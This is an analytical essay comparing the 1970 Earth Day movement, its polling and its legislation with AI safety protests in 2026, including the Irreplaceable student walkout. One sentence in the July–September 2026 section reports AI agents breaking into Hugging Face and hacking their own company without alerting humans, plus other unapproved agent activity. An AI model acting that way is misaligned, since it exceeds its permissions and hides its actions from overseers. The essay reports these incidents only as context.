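Defenders of the professionals can reply that a law like the Clean Air Act is useless without people who know how to enforce it. In 1970 the Sierra Club and four other groups won an appeals court ruling that required the secretary of agriculture to act on their request to stop the use of DDT or explain why he would not. Readers had not achieved this by writing letters in the eight years since *Silent Spring*. More lawsuits followed before the EPA banned DDT in 1972.

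Billings and his Republican colleague Thomas Jorling went through the clean-air bill replacing "may" with "shall", so that officials were required to act and not just allowed to. The act also let ordinary citizens sue a polluter, or the EPA itself if it failed to do its duty. The idea came from Joseph Sax, a law professor at Michigan, and Muskie reportedly hated it at first. A resident who wanted to sue needed a lawyer and expert witnesses, which the new groups had. In 1976 the Natural Resources Defense Council won a case that forced the EPA to set a limit on lead in the air. The limit helped children in cities like St. Louis, though it did nothing about the lead paint in their homes.

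Both sides have a good case because one is talking about enforcing laws and the other about passing them. The specialists were much better than a crowd at making officials carry out a law. But the lawyers relied on statutes that Congress had passed when politicians of both parties feared the voters, and no lawsuit could recreate that fear. A movement that stopped involving people locally would find it harder to get new laws passed than to defend existing ones.

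Environmental Action tried to do some of both. It lobbied in Washington and its staff made decisions collectively, but it stayed small and closed in 1996. By then it had let the League of Conservation Voters take over the Dirty Dozen name. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Environmental Group Targets Democrat*, the league gave candidates more than $1 million in the 1994 election cycle.

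## How much Earth Day itself changed

In 1970 members of Congress voted as if a great many people cared about pollution, and they were right. But the public's concern may have had little to do with Earth Day. It is also unclear whether the people who cared came from a wider range of backgrounds than the members of the old conservation clubs. Writers on Earth Day often fail to separate these questions, and so treat evidence of growing concern as evidence that Earth Day caused it.

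### The rise in the polls

In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three they most wanted the government to work on soon. Only 17 percent chose "reducing pollution of air and water", which came ninth. When Gallup asked again in late April 1970, just after Earth Day, 53 percent chose pollution, which came second, three points behind crime. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, in which the research institute Resources for the Future reviewed a decade of polling, found no sign that Gallup repeated the question later in the 1970s.

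Two polls five years apart can't show when people changed their minds. The Opinion Research Corporation, a commercial polling firm, asked more often. Its interviewers wanted to know how serious air and water pollution were in the respondent's own area compared with other parts of the country. Hazel Erskine, who compiled old polls for the journal *Public Opinion Quarterly*, printed the results in 1972 and called the change "a miracle of public opinion". These are the percentages who answered "very serious" or "somewhat serious":

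| | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 28 | 48 | 53 | 55 | 69 |
| Water pollution | 35 | 49 | 52 | 58 | 74 |

About two-thirds of the rise in public concern about air pollution, and three-fifths of the rise for water pollution, had happened by 1968, before the Santa Barbara spill and before Nelson proposed a teach-in. The oil industry was also tracking public opinion. Climate Files' *1967 API Public Opinion Survey on Air and Water Pollution* describes a survey for the American Petroleum Institute in which three-quarters of people wanted carmakers to fit pollution controls even if that made cars more expensive. The institute concluded that most of the public did not know what industry was doing to reduce pollution.

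The rest of the rise came between 1968 and 1970, the same period as the oil spill, Nixon's first promises on pollution and months of publicity for Earth Day. We can't tell from these polls how much each contributed. Gallup's 53 percent may also have been a temporary peak, since the interviews took place just after heavy television news coverage of pollution.

### Did interest fade?

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that the American public rarely concentrates on any domestic problem for long, even if it is important and unsolved. He called this pattern the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages. At first the problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only specialists care. Then an event alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve the problem quickly. Next they learn what a solution would cost, and that many of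 them benefit from whatever is causing the problem. Interest declines as they get discouraged or bored and another issue comes along. Finally the problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, in a stage that the political scientist Matthew Cahn, summarising Downs, calls a "twilight".

Downs thought that agencies and programmes founded when public interest is highest usually outlive it. Hogwood (1985) compared polls with the dates when the federal government created or reorganised its agencies, and found that these changes usually peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards. The EPA, which opened in December 1970, fits this pattern.

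Downs also expected the environment to hold attention longer than most issues, as the conservative blog Power Line points out. Pollution threatened nearly everyone, and people could blame it on rich companies.

Whether he was right depends on which poll question one uses. In *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day* (1996), Karlyn Bowman, who studies polls at a Washington think tank, borrows the sociologist Robert Mitchell's distinction between salience and strength of opinion. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds. Strength of opinion is how serious they think it is and how committed they are to solving it. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem without giving them a list.

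The pollster Louis Harris asked people which two or three problems they most wanted the president or Congress to address, and mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970. By 1977 most people named the cost of living and unemployment. Mentions of the environment reached 1 percent in only one of ten national polls between January 1994 and January 1995.

Opinions about pollution, however, grew stronger. When Harris asked about air pollution directly, the share calling it "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in the autumn of 1976. For water pollution, the share rose from 40 to 67 percent. This series begins in 1973, so part of the rise could be a recovery from an earlier dip. But the period included a deep recession, which on Downs's account should have weakened concern. The share who saw progress against pollution also rose, from 50 percent in 1972 to 59 percent in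 1976, according to Resources for the Future's *The Public Speaks Again*, so people weren't reacting to a sense that nothing was being done.

Most people also told pollsters they would pay to protect the environment. In 1975 the Opinion Research Corporation asked whether it was more important to pay the costs of protecting the environment or to keep prices and taxes down and risk more pollution. Six in ten chose to pay, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Despite Recession Environment Wins Out Over Resource Shortages*, and 68 percent did by 1977. Support was weaker when jobs were at stake. In 1977, 42 percent put industrial production and jobs first, 29 percent put cutting pollution first, and 18 percent said both mattered.

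Bowman distrusts most of these questions because they ask people to affirm a value without giving anything up for it. When General Electric asked about specific sums of money in 1981, nearly half of respondents said they would pay $5 to do something about air pollution, 27 percent would pay $50, and 6 percent would pay $500. So Downs may have been right that costs put people off, and the usual polls would have missed it.

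The public seems to have stopped thinking much about pollution without turning against the effort to control it. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, found that support lasted through the ups and downs of the next two decades and then rose substantially. That support was probably enough to keep the laws of 1970 in place. A politician who wanted to repeal the Clean Air Act would have had to persuade a public that still favoured it, whereas passing a similar new law would have required some of the excitement of 1970.

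### What the rain can show

None of these polls compares people who had an Earth Day with people who did not. Comparing towns that held large events with towns that held small ones would not help much, because the towns with large events probably already cared more. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, used the weather to avoid this problem, since rain does not depend on a town's views about the environment. If rain on 22 April 1970 kept some people away from marches and clean-ups, and the wet places were otherwise much like the dry ones, any difference between them years later was probably an effect of the day.

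Researchers subtracted each county's average rainfall for 22 April from its rainfall on that day in 1970, to separate unusual weather from a generally wet climate. Much of the country had good weather, but the Northeast and the northern plains had more rain, and almost every state had some. The researchers then looked at the 1970s and 1980s, when no other large national Earth Day could confuse the comparison.

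To measure attitudes, they used the General Social Survey, a large national survey in which interviewers asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "improving and protecting the environment". The answers, from 1977 to 1993, included about 5,200 from people who had been under 20 on Earth Day. In that group, 74 percent said "too little". Four extra millimetres of rain, a typical difference between counties, lowered that figure by about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error running from about half a point to 5 points. Among respondents of all ages, the effect disappears with the full set of controls.

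They also found more carbon monoxide, which comes largely from car exhaust, in places where it had rained. In the years up to 1988, a typical difference in rain was associated with an extra 0.115 parts per million, about 4% of the fall in the average level over the period. The effect became statistically significant only in 1975.

In the records for 1980 to 1988, the most startling result is that ten extra millimetres of rain on Earth Day was associated with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the chance that a baby had a congenital abnormality. About 1 percent of babies had one, so four extra millimetres would mean a relative increase of roughly a tenth.

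To check whether their results were due to chance, Hungerman and Moorthy repeated the analysis about 500 times with rain from other April days between 1968 and 1990, which should not have mattered. Only about 1 percent of those days produced a larger effect on young people's support for spending than Earth Day did, and the result for birth defects was just as unusual. The figure for carbon monoxide was 8 percent, which is weaker evidence than researchers normally accept. Rain on the days around Earth Day generally predicted nothing. Rain on Earth Day also did not predict birth defects from 1969 to 1971, which was too early for the event to have had any effect.

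These checks make chance a less likely explanation, but they don't show how rain on Earth Day could have had such large effects. It would have to have reduced participation, and the evidence for that is thin. In a 1973 survey of 1,308 young adults, 48 said they had taken part in a demonstration or protest in 1970. In most versions of the analysis, four millimetres of rain lowered that share by a little under one percentage point, but in the simplest version it made no difference. Most Earth Day events took place in schools, where assemblies could go ahead in the rain. It is hard to believe that such a small change in turnout could have raised the number of birth defects by a tenth more than a decade later.

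The carbon monoxide result has a similar problem. Children who had a dry Earth Day may have grown up to drive less or buy cleaner cars, but people who had been under 20 in 1970 were only about a quarter of drivers in 1975. Hungerman and Moorthy calculate that each of these drivers would have had to cut emissions by about 30 percent to account for the whole result. They find this plausible because the average car's emissions fell by 40 percent over the same years. But new technology and federal rules caused much of that fall, in wet and dry counties alike.

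They also tested for effects on ozone, sulphur dioxide and low birth weight, and found none. They had a reason to expect no effect on the two pollutants, which can drift hundreds of miles from their source. Still, the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that one will appear to show an effect by chance.

The General Social Survey recorded where people lived when they answered, which might not be where they had lived in 1970. If Earth Day worked by impressing the children who went to it, Earth Day rain in someone's current town should matter less for people who grew up elsewhere. Among those under 20 on Earth Day, it mattered about as much for newcomers as for people who had stayed. Perhaps the event changed local habits that newcomers picked up, or perhaps places with a good Earth Day attracted people who already cared. The estimates for newcomers are too imprecise to show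 which explanation is right, or to rule out a cause other than Earth Day.

The result for young people's attitudes is the most believable of the three, because it is modest and links the event to the outcome in a single step. Other evidence about that generation is mixed. Bowman reports that 43 percent of students entering college in 1971 said that helping to clean up the environment was very important to them, compared with 23 percent in 1994. Most of the 1971 students had been in high school on Earth Day and may have kept some of its enthusiasm, or they may have been responding to pollution still being in the news. Kanagy, Humphrey and Firebaugh (1994), in *Surging Environmentalism*, examined 8,311 answers to the General Social Survey from the 1980s. Concern grew partly because younger generations were replacing older ones, but more of the growth came from people of all ages changing their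 minds, so a generation whose views formed in 1970 can explain only part of it.

The study also can't show whether Earth Day changed the country as a whole. Television coverage and the Clean Air Act reached wet and dry counties alike, so their effects cancel out in the comparison. Hungerman and Moorthy acknowledge this and think any national benefits would add to the local ones. That is reasonable, but comparing counties by weather can't establish that there were national benefits. Even the wettest counties could hold an Earth Day, so they don't show what would have happened without one. The method therefore can't measure how much Earth Day contributed to the jump in Gallup's poll from 17 to 53 percent.

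### Members and sympathisers

Critics kept calling environmentalism elitist long after 1970. They could mean that environmentalists came from privileged backgrounds, that they were passing off their own interests as the public's, or that their reforms burdened the poor more than the rich. Any one of these charges could be true without the others.

Hendee's surveys had shown that club members were unusually well educated and well off. The people who told pollsters they were worried about pollution were much more ordinary. Van Liere and Dunlap (1980), in *The Social Bases of Environmental Concern*, reviewed 21 studies of what kinds of people were concerned. Education was moderately related to concern, with correlations mostly between 0.15 and 0.40, where zero means no connection and one means a perfect connection. Younger people and liberals also tended to be more concerned. Income had no consistent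 link with concern, and in some surveys richer people were slightly less concerned than poorer ones.

Several characteristics, including income, together typically explained only 10 to 15 percent of the differences in people's environmental concern, which suggests that concern was widespread. Income was therefore a poor predictor of whether someone wanted cleaner air, though it predicted Sierra Club membership better.

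This shows that sympathisers were a broad group in the 1970s, but not that the group had recently become broader. Showing that would require surveys from before and after the surge. Van Liere and Dunlap list one study with results for 1968, 1969 and 1970. The link between education and seeing the environment as a problem fell from 0.51 to 0.28 and then to 0.22, on a slightly different scale. The link with income rose from 0.22 to 0.32 and then fell to 0.09. On these figures, concern was spreading from educated people to everyone else in the years when the campaign for Earth Day was building. This is only one study, though, and Van Liere and Dunlap describe its education results as fairly consistent over time.

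They left race out because so few researchers had studied it, which is a serious gap given how many Black activists criticised or boycotted Earth Day. In response to the 1977 question about pollution and jobs, 36 percent of nonwhite respondents put reducing pollution first, compared with 29 percent of the whole sample. This suggests that Black Americans who stayed away in 1970 may still have cared about air pollution. People could agree with Hatcher and Young's complaints about the country's priorities and still want cleaner air.

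Participants were probably also a broader group than members, though partly because so many of them were schoolchildren. A public school takes in most of the families around it, a reach that a club admitting members through sponsors, as the Sierra Club did in the 1950s, could never have matched. But the movement could not call on pupils the following year just because they had attended an assembly.

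Clean air laws helped many people who had never joined an environmental group, so it would be unfair to say that environmentalists were mainly looking after themselves. Some homeowners, though, did use environmental arguments to keep other people out of their neighbourhoods. The complaint that costs were unfairly shared is stronger, because pollution rules in general seem to have taken a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. A catalytic converter, for example, added about the same amount to the price of a car whoever bought it. Rules against poisons in factories or toxic waste were more likely to favour poorer people, who were exposed to more of both.

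### Rival explanations for the rise

If most of the increase in concern came before Earth Day, something else must have started it. In *Beauty, Health, and Permanence* (1987), the historian Samuel Hays emphasised rising incomes and education after the Second World War. Families who had a house, a car and some leisure began to want clean and pleasant surroundings, much as Galbraith had said they should. This explains why a mass movement appeared in the 1960s rather than the 1930s, and why suburban families were so prominent in it.

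Affluence explains the timing less well. Incomes and schooling rose fairly steadily for twenty years, whereas the share of people who thought air pollution was serious in their area jumped by 20 points between 1965 and 1966. The rich were also not clearly more concerned about the environment than the poor, and the recession of the mid-1970s did not reduce concern, which suggests that it was not a luxury. Hays can still be right about the country as a whole, because growing wealth may have changed what everyone expected. Education was also the only part of social class that predicted concern.

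People's concern about pollution was partly a response to what they could see and smell. In a 1970 poll in Oregon, city residents were far more likely than rural ones to report air pollution in their own community, an association of 0.57. When interviewers asked about the state as a whole, the association was only 0.19. But visible pollution does not seem to be the whole explanation, since neither the deadly smog at Donora nor Cleveland's earlier river fires had set off a national movement. Harris also found that concern about air pollution almost doubled between 1973 and 1976, while most people thought things were getting better. Accidents like the Santa Barbara spill are also a weak explanation, since the largest rise in the polls on air pollution came well before that spill.

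Competition between the parties explains the strict laws of 1970 better than it explains the public concern behind them. Nixon and Muskie competed to propose stricter laws because they believed voters already cared. They may then have increased that concern, since a president who talks about pollution gets it into the news. Among the general public, Democrats were only slightly more concerned than Republicans, so each party had something to gain. The competition did not last. In September 1972, Ted Garrish's *Environment Polling Data* (1972) gave Nixon's environmental adviser the campaign's figures on the issue, which dated from June because the campaign had left environmental questions out of its September polls. One set of polls proves little, but a campaign that still feared losing votes over pollution would probably have kept asking about it.

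Of the explanations for environmentalism's growth, Rome's emphasis on organisers gives Earth Day the largest role. Walt Pomeroy, a geology student, led a clean-up of the Kalamazoo River in Albion, Michigan, on 22 April. The city turned the stretch of riverbank into a park and opened a recycling centre. Pomeroy later founded a confederation that came to represent more than 100 student groups, and he became a regional vice president of the Audubon Society. Hungerman and Moorthy, who tell his story, warn that he might have had a similar career without Earth Day. Their finding about young people's attitudes fits the idea that local events mattered, but it can't show whether the organisers were the reason.

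Organising can explain the rise in concern in 1966 only if it includes the work of the women who had been campaigning against smog and sewage for years, as it probably should. Their work, together with *Silent Spring* and the campaigns against nuclear fallout, fits the timing of the rise better than anything that happened in 1970. Affluence and education made the public receptive to these campaigns, and there was plenty of pollution to cite. The political parties then turned the concern into law.

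Japan's experience also suggests that Earth Day should not get too much credit for the laws. Japan had no comparable national event, but its parliament passed fourteen pollution laws in a single session at the end of 1970. People there had suffered from mercury poisoning and severe industrial smog, and local groups had been protesting for years. American politicians might likewise have acted without Earth Day. But Earth Day gave thousands of Americans a reason to form committees, find speakers and book halls that spring, which they would not otherwise have had.

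## The student walkout against AI development in October 2026

On Saturday 21 March 2026, about 200 people joined the "Stop the AI Race" protest outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. They wanted AI companies to agree to stop building more powerful systems. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, whose reporter was there, calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Earlier ones had drawn closer to 25 people. Seven months later, campaigners tried something much more like Earth Day by asking students across the country to walk out of class on the same day.

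### A protest aimed at insiders

Reporters did not agree on the size of the March crowd. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts it between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and describes the protesters as mostly men and nearly all white. Some of their signs would have puzzled a passer-by, such as one alluding to the wording OpenAI's board used when it briefly dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

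The protest was small partly by choice. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," its head organiser, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI. He most wanted to reach Anthropic's employees. He asked each company to commit to a pause if all the others did, which employees could support without asking their company to fall behind its rivals.

Trazzi had tried this approach before. In September 2025 he and Denys Sheremet spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office, then stopped for health reasons. Four months later a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined, and he replied, "I think so." Trazzi counts the strike as a success, but Hassabis's answer committed DeepMind to nothing, and he might have given it without the strike. Although they took place on the pavement,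 both protests were closer to an inside strategy than to a mass movement.

A planning dispute in Michigan had probably drawn a bigger crowd than the March protest. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a meeting in Howell Township, which has about 8,000 inhabitants, to object to a billion-dollar data centre. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting went on past two in the morning. One organiser said the crowd included goths with nose rings and grandmothers with walkers. Nearly two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, a worry that Understanding AI considers greatly exaggerated because factories and farms use far more.

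### What the polls found

An NBC survey from early 2026 found that 26 percent of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46 percent a negative one. According to Transformer, voters felt worse about AI on balance than about Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. In October, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, the broadcaster France 24 reported considerable support for a moratorium on AI development and cited a study in which 71 percent of Americans expected AI to cause job losses. Those who expected job losses did not necessarily want development to stop.

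Most of the protesters in San Francisco in March came out because they worried that AI could wipe out humanity, a concern few people shared. In a 2025 survey by Seismic, which Transformer cites, that risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. The survey also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but most of the protesters were men.

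The NBC poll was taken before the events of the summer, so it can't show how they affected opinion. It also measured whether people liked AI, not how much they thought about it.

### July to September 2026

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked OpenAI itself without alerting any human, and that Anthropic disclosed unapproved activity by its own agents. Late that month more than 1,200 AI workers, including senior executives at rival companies, asked the American government to help build tools to control the pace of development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly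 resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also said they supported a slowdown, but WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) notes that they disagreed on how to achieve one. On 17 September Stop the AI Race held another rally, outside the Dreamforce technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

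### Irreplaceable and its demand

Irreplaceable, the organisation behind the walkout, launched on 28 August, eleven days before Coxon resigned. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), its founders were climate activists, leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. Irreplaceable has three stated aims. "A say" means that ordinary people should decide how and where AI gets used. "A stake" means an economy that works for everyone, not just for AI companies. "A slowdown" means preventing systems that could threaten humanity's existence. In a notice to job applicants, Irreplaceable calls that last danger superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Somebody worried about a layoff or an electricity bill could support the first two aims without having a view on the third.

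Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for bringing in millions of people in 2026, then gathering unions, parents, teachers, nurses and religious leaders in 2027 to agree on a federal agenda. The group would then press candidates in the 2028 election and lobby the new president and Congress in 2029, so that binding rules would be in force by 1 January 2030. But by the autumn of 2026, before the coalition was due to agree on its agenda, Irreplaceable was already asking people to sign a demand, "Freeze AI Now". The news in September may have made a freeze seem worth asking for early.

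The organisers wanted a pause on new AI development until the public had more say in how companies use the technology, a share in its benefits and stronger protection from its dangers. These conditions have no obvious test, so the pause could last a few months or indefinitely, depending on who judged whether companies had met them. Even so, the demand was far more definite than anything Earth Day's national office had asked for, and it gave opponents something to attack.

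Critics were already attacking the slowdown that company leaders had proposed. David Bellamy is a researcher at an institute whose AI model he thinks is about six months behind the best. WKAR quotes him as saying that after an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate". Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. If Congress imposed a freeze, that would remove the grounds for the lawsuit, but Bellamy's objection would still apply. President Trump was the loudest opponent of any slowdown.

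Irreplaceable's sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, says that the public should determine the future of AI, "not big tech CEOs", but it also quotes two of those chief executives, Amodei and Altman, on the danger. A warning is more persuasive from someone who would lose money if others acted on it. However, Amodei had called for slowing AI development, while the protesters wanted to stop it.

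The page presents the campaign for a nuclear freeze as a model. It says that experts called the idea naive, that a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982, and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The crowd was real, but the freeze never became law, and the first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came five years later, after a change of leadership in Moscow. The page also says that people "walked out" in 1982, but the rally was on a Saturday, when most of them had no work or school to leave.

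### Partners and money

The walkout page at first listed 18 partner organisations, and Irreplaceable later added four more. They include National Nurses United, a union; Public Citizen, a consumer group; the Women's March; Food & Water Watch; and the Sunrise Movement, which organises young people on climate change. Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control are also partners, but most of the others had mainly worked on issues other than AI. The campaign had a much wider range of allied organisations than the crowd outside Anthropic had in March.

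The walkout had limited reach among conservatives. None of its better-known partners is conservative, although there were conservatives the organizers could have asked. In September, Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Trump, and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, both called for restrictions on AI at the same conference in Washington. Nelson, by contrast, looked for a Republican co-chair for Earth Day before he had a staff, a budget or a date.

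The campaign's funding is less clear. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable does not disclose its donors and offered organisers $2,000 a week to each cover about a dozen campuses. The article adds that one of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with funding from effective altruists, and that the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable originated there. If so, members of the AI safety movement helped start the coalition rather than just joining one that climate and labour groups had built.

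Protos covers cryptocurrency and is openly hostile. It mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a crypto exchange who once supported effective altruism, but his crimes have no bearing on Irreplaceable. Its claims about the Center for AI Safety are second-hand. An unnamed sceptic in the article calls the campaign astroturf, meaning a paid effort posing as a popular one. Paid organisers don't prove that, since Earth Day had them too. A nurses' union also has its own reasons to worry about AI. But the United Auto Workers' support for Earth Day was public knowledge, and people can judge a campaign more fairly when they know who is paying for it.

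### The walkout on 20 October

The walkout took place on a Tuesday, two weeks before the midterm elections. Protos had reported a target of more than 100 colleges. News reports mostly give a figure of about 50, but they differ on whether it refers to cities, campuses or both. KQED reported 50 "cities and college campuses", the Florida television station WTXL more than 50 expected locations, and UA.News more than 50 cities. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* says more than 50 college campuses and cites Irreplaceable. The other reports may well rely on the same claim. Anyone could register a walkout on Irreplaceable's website, so a listed location might have been a large rally or a few friends.

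No national count exists, and few reporters gave a figure even for the event they attended. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where the speakers included a Stop the AI Race organiser. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reports "dozens" at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. If 50 places each drew 25 to 100 people, the national total was between 1,250 and 5,000. The higher figure is about the size of the crowd that came to see students bury a car in San Jose in 1970. This estimate is only a guess from two small crowds, and the Boston rally, for which organisers expected students from seven universities, may have been much larger than either.

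The San Francisco crowd was also much smaller than the one in March. The March protest was on a Saturday, when it is easier for people with jobs to come, and it was the only event of its kind that day. Still, the campaign seems to have spread to many more places without drawing large crowds in the places where people counted attendance.

Students' concerns varied from place to place. At Florida A&M, a historically Black university, students from Dream Defenders, a racial justice group, focused on how the authorities could use AI to monitor people and their communities. One student, Adriana Clanton, also worried about employers' software rejecting applicants before a recruiter saw them. Like the cast of *Black Survival* in St. Louis, these students used a national day to raise a problem their own community had particular reason to fear.

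In Denver the protesters met outside the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity. Their organiser, John Henry Williams, told Denver7 that he wanted a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres. In nearby Golden, Genevieve Morrison, an environmental engineering student at the Colorado School of Mines, talked about cheating in exams, the climate, and classmates who had studied programming for four years and were now competing with AI for work.

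Boston 25 News (2026) reported that students from Northeastern University were calling for regulation. At the State House, Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, demanded "educators, not ed-tech". A local group, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, sponsored the rally, according to *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (Boston 25 News, 2026).

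None of the students whom reporters quoted in Florida, Colorado or Boston mentioned losing control of AI. A freeze on development would do little about several of the complaints they did raise. Police, employers and schools could keep using the software they already have. A freeze might reduce demand for new data centres, but companies would still want some to run existing models.

On the same day, a few dozen students marched at San Diego State University to demand that the California State University system end its contract with OpenAI. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) does not connect the march with Irreplaceable. The system had recently renewed the contract for three years at $39 million, after cutting jobs to save money. A 2025 survey found that most students used ChatGPT, but the vast majority of them used the free version rather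 than the one the system paid for. The marchers carried signs about various issues, including immigration enforcement and the Israeli military, but they made one specific demand, which the system could grant.

### Humans in Control

One of the walkout's partners, Humans in Control, was building support more slowly. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026. In an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Humans in Control (2026) describes itself as cross-partisan and says it wants AI safeguards to be a serious issue in the 2028 election. It focuses on states that vote early in the presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates of either party before their positions are settled. Its long-term goal is an international agreement not to develop superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

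The group uses what it calls a snowflake model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and run their own teams. It accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but not from their founders or top executives. ENACT's critics in 1970 would have favored a similar restriction on donations.

On 10 August Jon Warnow succeeded Gates as executive director. Warnow is usually described as a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, which the writer Bill McKibben started in 2008 with him and several other young graduates of Middlebury College. According to the announcement, Warnow also helped organise the People's Climate March, which brought hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets of New York in 2014, and he has much more experience than Gates of building and managing a grassroots organisation, which had become the group's main task.

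Humans in Control admits that it is too early to know whether the model works. It has found people willing to volunteer, but it says it matters more whether they stay and build teams that can carry on without close direction from staff. It planned a day of action called "AI Reality Check" for 14 November, when volunteers across the country would give presentations on the risks of AI. This was closer to a teach-in than the walkout had been. Attendance figures for the day are hard to find.

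### Protests in November

The protests that followed were mostly small. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after it raised about $81 billion. Elbadil's report *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) counts about thirty protesters outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, where police arrested several people. The protesters' demands included freezing AI, ending the wars and abolishing the immigration enforcement agency. About three times as many people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, where one group wanted a worldwide ban on AI systems that improve themselves. The San Francisco turnout was less than half of Understanding AI's figure for March, although this protest took place on a Thursday morning.

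AI in schools was becoming a separate cause. In November Google said that schools that banned AI would not be able to use its search engine, because AI was now so much a part of it. According to Seminera, in *Protests in Chicago After Google Warns Schools About Disabling AI Feature*, about thirty people, mostly parents and educators, protested outside Google's office in Chicago, where the school district had blocked pupils' access to generative AI. A local group, Illinois Families for Public Schools, led the rally. Another protest took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the same day.

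The largest of these protests began after an arts high school in New Haven, Connecticut, used AI to make a poster celebrating a pupil. He was upset that a school for artists would do this with his image, and he and another pupil planned a petition and then a walkout. Nearly 200 pupils took part, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026), which is more than in any published count from 20 October. Nothing in the report suggests that Irreplaceable was involved. The pupils already knew one another, the poster was in their own building, and their principal could have promised not to make another AI poster. On the day of the walkout, the school held an assembly and told pupils to discuss the positives and negatives of AI with the person next to them. The principal later wrote that she supported the pupils' right to express their opinions and that the school would mark those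 who had walked out as absent.

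## Which of the 1970 moves AI safety campaigners could use

The pupils in New Haven objected to a poster in their own school, and their principal could have given them what they wanted. Some of the campaigns that widened environmentalism also objected to something close to home and had someone to appeal to who could change it. But those campaigns depended on conditions that AI campaigners may not have, and most had drawbacks.

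| Move | Whom it brought in | What it needed | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm close to home | Parents, doctors, women's clubs | A harm people could find in their own food, air or water | The test ban cleaned up milk but left the arms race going |
| Scientists informing lay groups | Families who would never have joined a peace group | Independent experts with something to measure | The scientists' committee could not openly oppose bomb tests |
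| Local control of the message | Schools, towns, businessmen, hippies | Many local problems that belonged to one cause | Millions took part without agreeing on a demand |
| Campuses | Students, and some townspeople | Free time, halls, practice at protest | Leaders soon graduated, and Black students in Ann Arbor boycotted |
| Union support | Organised workers, with money and printing presses | A remedy that did not threaten members' jobs | Support weakened when jobs were scarce |
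| Accidents | Television viewers, petition signers | Pictures, a culprit, an existing sense of the problem | National newspapers lost interest within about a year |
| Electoral pressure | Young volunteers | Vulnerable incumbents and a local grievance | Campaigners had to make enemies by name |
| Sponsors from both parties | Politicians and voters who distrusted protesters | A cause that neither party owned | Politicians could give speeches without promising votes |

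### Harm close to home

A laboratory could find strontium-90 in a child's tooth, and anyone could see smoke. AI safety campaigners worry most that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. That hasn't happened, so campaigners can't show it to anyone and have to ask people to act on a forecast.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI when a pollster brings it up. But when Anthropic asked about a range of worries, job loss came first at 64 percent and rogue AI last at 27 percent, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner. Opinion on pollution was similar in the late 1970s, when most people thought it was serious but few named it among the problems they most wanted the government to address.

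Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, with action such as signing a petition in mind. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its future, came last.

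A ranking shows which message people prefer, but the one they like most still might not get anyone to a meeting. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score. Existential risk was not last with everyone, since people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and thought it was up to them to retrain.

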